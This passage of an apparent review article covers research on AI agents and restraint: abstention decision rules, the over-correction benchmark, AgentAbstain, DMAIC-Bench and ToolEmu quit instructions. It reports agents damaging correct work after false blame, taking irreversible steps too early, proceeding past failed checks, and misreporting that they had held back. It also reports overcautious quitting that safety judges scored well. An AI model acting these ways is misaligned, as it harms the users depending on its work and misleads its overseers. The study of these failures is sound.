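The saved copy restored the agent's old behaviour as closely as the measurements could show, while the three rewritten versions did not. This is expected, since the saved copy's text was identical to the original. The rewritten versions passed slightly fewer tasks than the original agent, though the difference could be due to chance, and the platform's check rejected all three. The comparison is rough because the rewritten versions were very similar to each other and the researchers tested them on a different set of tasks from the saved copy.

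Wang and Qi conclude that a change should go live without human approval only if the owner has kept the old version and measured how reliable the check is. If the old version is gone, undoing the change requires a new one, which has to pass the same check that wrongly approved the first.

Even an exact undo does not reverse what the agent did while the revision was in use. Restoring the old instructions would help the next customer, but it would not take back a refund that the agent had already issued. When the researchers ran three approved revisions on 50 tasks each, 20 of the 150 results changed from success to failure and 18 from failure to success, so the average success rate hardly moved. The 20 that got worse are about 13% of the results, compared with roughly 4% expected from an unchanged agent if its variation is equally likely in either direction.

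## Teaching agents to leave things alone

When an agent can't take back a mistake, it has to decide beforehand whether to act at all. Suppose it has a chance $p$ of improving the result by $G$ and a chance $q$ of making it worse by $L$, and that doing nothing scores zero. On average, acting is better than abstaining only if

$$pG > qL.$$

For example, if an agent has a 70% chance of gaining 0.2 and a 30% chance of losing 0.6, the expected change in its score from acting is $0.7 \times 0.2 - 0.3 \times 0.6 = -0.04$, so it should abstain even though it would usually succeed. If it has a 30% chance of gaining 0.6 and a 70% chance of losing 0.2, the expected change is +0.04, so it should act. But if it acted on many such tasks, its negative-score ratio would be 70%. Acting only when the expected change is positive therefore gives the highest mean score but not the lowest ratio.

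The rule works only if the agent's estimates are calibrated, meaning they match what happens. When an agent gives itself a 70% chance of success, it should succeed about 70% of the time. In the first example, the agent needs a 75% chance of success to break even. If it wrongly believed its chance was 80%, it would value acting at +0.04 and go ahead. It would also go ahead if it had the chances right but expected failure to lose only 0.4, because it would then value acting at +0.02.

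Training can teach a model which action usually does better without teaching it by how much. *Agents' Last Doubt* gives the example of an action that does better than the alternative by 0.9 in 11% of cases and worse by 0.1 in the other 89%. The action is slightly better on average, but a model trained by ranking pairs of single outcomes would learn to prefer the alternative because it does better more often.

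An agent's confidence can be useful even when it is poorly calibrated. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models' probabilities on multiple-choice questions are badly calibrated but still help to predict which answers are correct. If an agent is more confident on the tasks it gets right, its owner can find a sensible confidence cut-off for acting by testing.

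### Work that is already correct

If work is already correct, changing it can only do harm. Mao and colleagues built 365 tasks in which an agent encounters a false claim that finished work caused a fault. The claim may come from a colleague, a forged security notice, a misleading log or the agent's own confused notes, and the agent decides what to do about it. In about half the tasks, the agent inherits the work along with records that support it, and in the rest it has just done and checked the work itself. The agent can't access the facts that would disprove the claim, which may be on a supplier's private dashboard, for example, so it should leave the work unchanged and ask for them.

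The damage is the share of a fixed set of later events that fail when the researchers replay them on the final state. In one task, the program being blamed splits bills so that the parts add up to the exact cent. The replay makes 12 equal and 5 weighted splits, and all 17 work at the start. If an agent breaks only the weighted splits, the damage is 5/17, or 0.29. Rewriting the code does no damage if every split still adds up.

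Across 14 models run in the Claude Code harness, the over-correction rate (the share of runs that damaged the work) ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. The table shows five of these models. The average loss is the mean harm divided by the over-correction rate.

| Model | Over-correction rate | Average loss in damaging runs | Damaging runs in which the agent had first cited the supporting evidence |
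|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12.5% | 0.50 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19.7% | 0.68 | 59% |
| Grok-4.5 | 27.3% | 0.75 | 12% |
| Hy3 | 30.7% | 0.73 | 38% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.7% | 0.78 | 18% |

The weakest models usually accepted the blame and then made a harmful change. The two Claude models did damage less often, but in most of the runs where they did, they had already cited the evidence for keeping the work. More information would probably not have helped in these cases, because the agent had the relevant evidence and acted against it. A language model judged whether each agent had used the evidence, and it agreed with experts on 88% of 60 sampled runs.

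Mao and colleagues tried three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four harnesses. Without any remedy, 41.9% of runs did damage.

- An instruction not to reverse verified work without new, checkable evidence in the workspace cut this to 13.2%.
- A gate that blocked destructive actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action cut it to 11.9%.
- The same gate, switched on only when the recent record looked like a false confession or a failure to use the evidence, cut it to 10.8%.

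These are large reductions, but every accusation in the study is false, so an agent that never changed anything would have a rate of 0%. The instruction requires evidence, which the researchers deliberately kept out of every workspace, so on these tasks it amounts to telling the agent to change nothing. If an accusation were true but the evidence was outside the workspace, an agent following the same instruction would leave a real fault in place. Mao and colleagues leave tests with true accusations to future work.

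### Less harm or less work

The main objection to teaching restraint is that it may lower the negative-score ratio only by making the agent do less useful work. A tester can check this by varying how confident the agent must be before it acts, then plotting the number of tasks it improves against the number it makes worse. Here are invented results for 100 tasks.

| Confidence needed to act | Tasks improved | Tasks made worse | Tasks improved if the agent abstained at random and made as many worse |
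|---|---|---|---|
| None (always acts) | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| 50% | 56 | 18 | 36 |
| 70% | 45 | 8 | 16 |
| 90% | 20 | 2 | 4 |
| Never acts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining at random reduces both numbers in the same proportion, so it plots as a straight line from always acting to never acting. A method that picks out the harmful tasks, rather than only making the agent do less, lies above this line, as the 50%, 70% and 90% thresholds do here.

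The best threshold depends on the sizes of the gains and losses. If the average gain and loss are equal, the 50% threshold is slightly better than the 70% threshold, with a net result of 38 gains compared with 37. If the average loss is twice the average gain, the 70% threshold is clearly better, with a net result of 29 gains compared with 20.

A study can make this comparison only if it includes tasks on which the agent should act. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 263 pairs of tasks for *AgentAbstain*, with the tasks in each pair differing in one detail. The agent should act on one task and refuse or ask on the other, where something such as a missing instruction, conflicting records or a broken tool makes acting wrong. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets none of the pairs right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25%.

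The best of the 17 models got fewer than 60% of the pairs right. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, but Gemini acted more readily. It was right on 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that called for restraint, compared with 76.5% and 79.0% for Opus.

Opus failed 21.0% of the restraint tasks and Gemini failed 34.6%. If Gemini had refused tasks at random until its failures fell to 21.0%, it would have been right on only about 55% of the tasks that called for action. Opus was right on 76.5% of them, so it didn't avoid failures just by acting less often. The study gives only one pair of rates for each agent because it didn't vary a threshold for acting.

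Agents sometimes fail to abstain properly without doing damage. In 17.8% of the restraint runs, they held back but didn't say so. This left the user uninformed but changed nothing. In another 22.3%, they went ahead with the wrong action or answer, and in about one in nine of these runs they also claimed to have held back.

An agent can also stop too late. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. An agent that stops at that point leaves the customer with no flight, which is worse than never having started. Before taking the first irreversible step, an agent needs to check that it can complete the task.

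### Stopping when a check fails

*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng et al., 2026) also compares matching cases, but the agent has to work out for itself whether it should go on. The 97 tasks come from industrial quality control, where one analysis often depends on another. For example, before studying what makes a product vary, an engineer checks the measuring instrument. If the instrument accounts for more than 30% of the measured variation, or distinguishes fewer than five categories, the later analysis is invalid. At 40 points in the tasks, some versions of the data pass such a check and others fail it.

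Across 13 models, agents made the right choice 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. They often recorded the failing result correctly and then ran the analysis it ruled out, which happened in 174 cases.

The 19% overstates the harm, because Peng and colleagues count a forbidden calculation as an error even if the agent leaves it out of its report. Experts read a sample of the reports and estimated that 47% (interval 31% to 61%) of the decisions at failed checks led to a report that acted on invalid evidence. This estimate is closer to the harm to a factory that relies on the report.

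The original instructions didn't say that stopping could count as finishing the task. The researchers reran all the tasks with instructions saying that a justified stop counted as completion and that continuing invalidly earned no credit.

| Model | Right when it should stop or change course | Right when it should continue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 23% → 79% | 82% → 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17% → 44% | 81% → 81% |
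| Kimi K3 | 17% → 27% | 82% → 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23% → 23% | 79% → 77% |

The second column covers 52 decisions and the third covers 248, so GPT-6 Astra gained about 29 correct stops or changes of course and lost about 37 correct continuations. This is a net improvement only if continuing wrongly does at least 1.3 times as much harm as failing to continue when it should. Astra still did much better than random stopping, which would have cut its correct continuations to about 22% while reducing wrong continuations by the same amount. Claude Fable 5.1 gained about 14 correct stops or changes of course and lost almost no correct continuations.

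Peng and colleagues then compared five conditions on 32 paired tasks: the original instructions, the permission to stop, a reworded permission, a plain statement of which checks must pass, and automatic warnings during the run. They used Astra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the models that had changed most and least. Each agent attempted every task three times under each condition.

Astra averaged 2.3 of 16 decision points right in both versions without the permission and 10.0 with it, and the reworded permission did about as well. DeepSeek averaged fewer than two with the permission and fewer than five with the rewording. It did better with the plain statement of the rules, which raised its accuracy at the failed checks by 25 points (interval 11 to 42) to 44%, while it continued correctly about as often as before. The warnings added another 5 points, which could be chance.

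The same statement of the rules made DeepSeek better at telling the two cases apart, but it mostly made Astra less likely to continue. Astra's correct continuations fell by 42 points (with an interval from 14 to 65), while its accuracy at failed checks rose by 12 points, which could be chance. An instruction that worked for one agent may therefore not work for another.

### Permission to quit

Bonagiri and colleagues tested a more general instruction with 12 models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 risky tasks in which a language model simulates the tools. The requests are harmless but leave out important information. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

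One set of instructions told the agent only that it could quit. A stricter set told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely, unless it could take a safe action or find the information safely. A language model scored the agent's safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. Permission to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by less than 0.01. The stricter instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03.

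These averages include several open-weight models that hardly ever quit. For the six commercial models, the stricter instructions raised safety by 0.64 and lowered helpfulness by 0.10. The table shows three of these models, without and with the stricter instructions.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
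| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |

The safety scores alone don't show that the agents quit the right tasks. An agent that quits immediately takes no risky actions, so it gets the full score of 3. If Claude 4 Sonnet had kept its original instructions and quit a random 72% of tasks at the start, its average safety score would have been about 2.45, higher than the 2.22 it achieved. Random quitting would also have beaten GPT-4o's score, but not GPT-5's (about 1.93 against the 2.11 it achieved).

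Bonagiri and colleagues argue that because helpfulness fell only slightly, the agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. But the judge's instructions allow credit for a clear explanation and a useful question. Claude 4 Sonnet went ahead with 28% of the tasks, and perfect scores on all of those would have added only 0.83 to its average. Its average was 1.03, so the judge must have given it credit for some tasks it quit. The helpfulness score therefore doesn't measure how many tasks the agent completed. And because every task is risky, the study can't show how much ordinary work the instructions to quit would prevent.

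### Predicting the result of each action

The controller in *Agents' Last Doubt* comes closest to applying the decision rule directly. To train it, the researchers saved the state of a simulated environment at 1,036 decision points. From copies of each state, they tried every allowed kind of action (asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change or making an irreversible one), then had the original agent finish the task. They valued each result by its success, minus a penalty for the interaction and another for any unauthorised irreversible action. A small language model learned to predict these three parts, and the controller chooses the action with the highest predicted value.

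Even on the kinds of task the researchers had used during development, the controller chose the worst action 13.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% for the fixed rule of always looking something up. On average, its actions on those tasks were worth slightly more than the best fixed action (by 0.009), but that difference could be chance.

Noisy training data are one likely reason for the controller's bad choices. The researchers tried each action only once from each state, and when they repeated the process, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. The controller also almost never asked the user, even where asking was best.

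In complete runs, the controller did best when it soon handed control back to the agent. With Qwen3-8B on the development tasks, the benchmark score fell by 0.071 when the controller kept control throughout. The score rose by 0.034 when the controller handed control back after proposing the same kind of action three times in a row. On unfamiliar tasks the gain was 0.022, which could be due to chance. Unauthorised irreversible actions became slightly more common in all three settings with published figures, so the higher scores don't mean less harm. The results include average scores but not the number of tasks that improved or got worse.

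### When doing nothing is costly

The decision rule gives the wrong answer if the agent measures gains and losses from the present state while the situation is getting worse. Suppose a website is answering 60% of requests and will fall to 20% by morning. The agent can try a repair that is equally likely to hold the site at 60% or take it down completely.

Compared with the present state, the repair has a 50% chance of changing nothing and a 50% chance of losing 60 points, an average loss of 30, so the agent would abstain. Compared with doing nothing, which would lose 40 points, the repair has a 50% chance of gaining 40 points and a 50% chance of losing 20, an average gain of 10. The agent should try the repair unless it has a better option.

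One such option is to call an engineer. If the engineer is certain to hold the site at 60%, handing over the problem is worth 40 points. But if nobody reads the message until morning, asking for help has the same result as doing nothing. An agent also risks less by trying a repair if it can undo a failed one.

Tests of restraint can easily fail to measure the harm caused by waiting. ToolEmu includes tools for dispatching emergency services and controlling traffic, but its safety judge scores only the risks of the actions the agent takes. An agent that quit instead of sending an ambulance could therefore get a perfect safety score.
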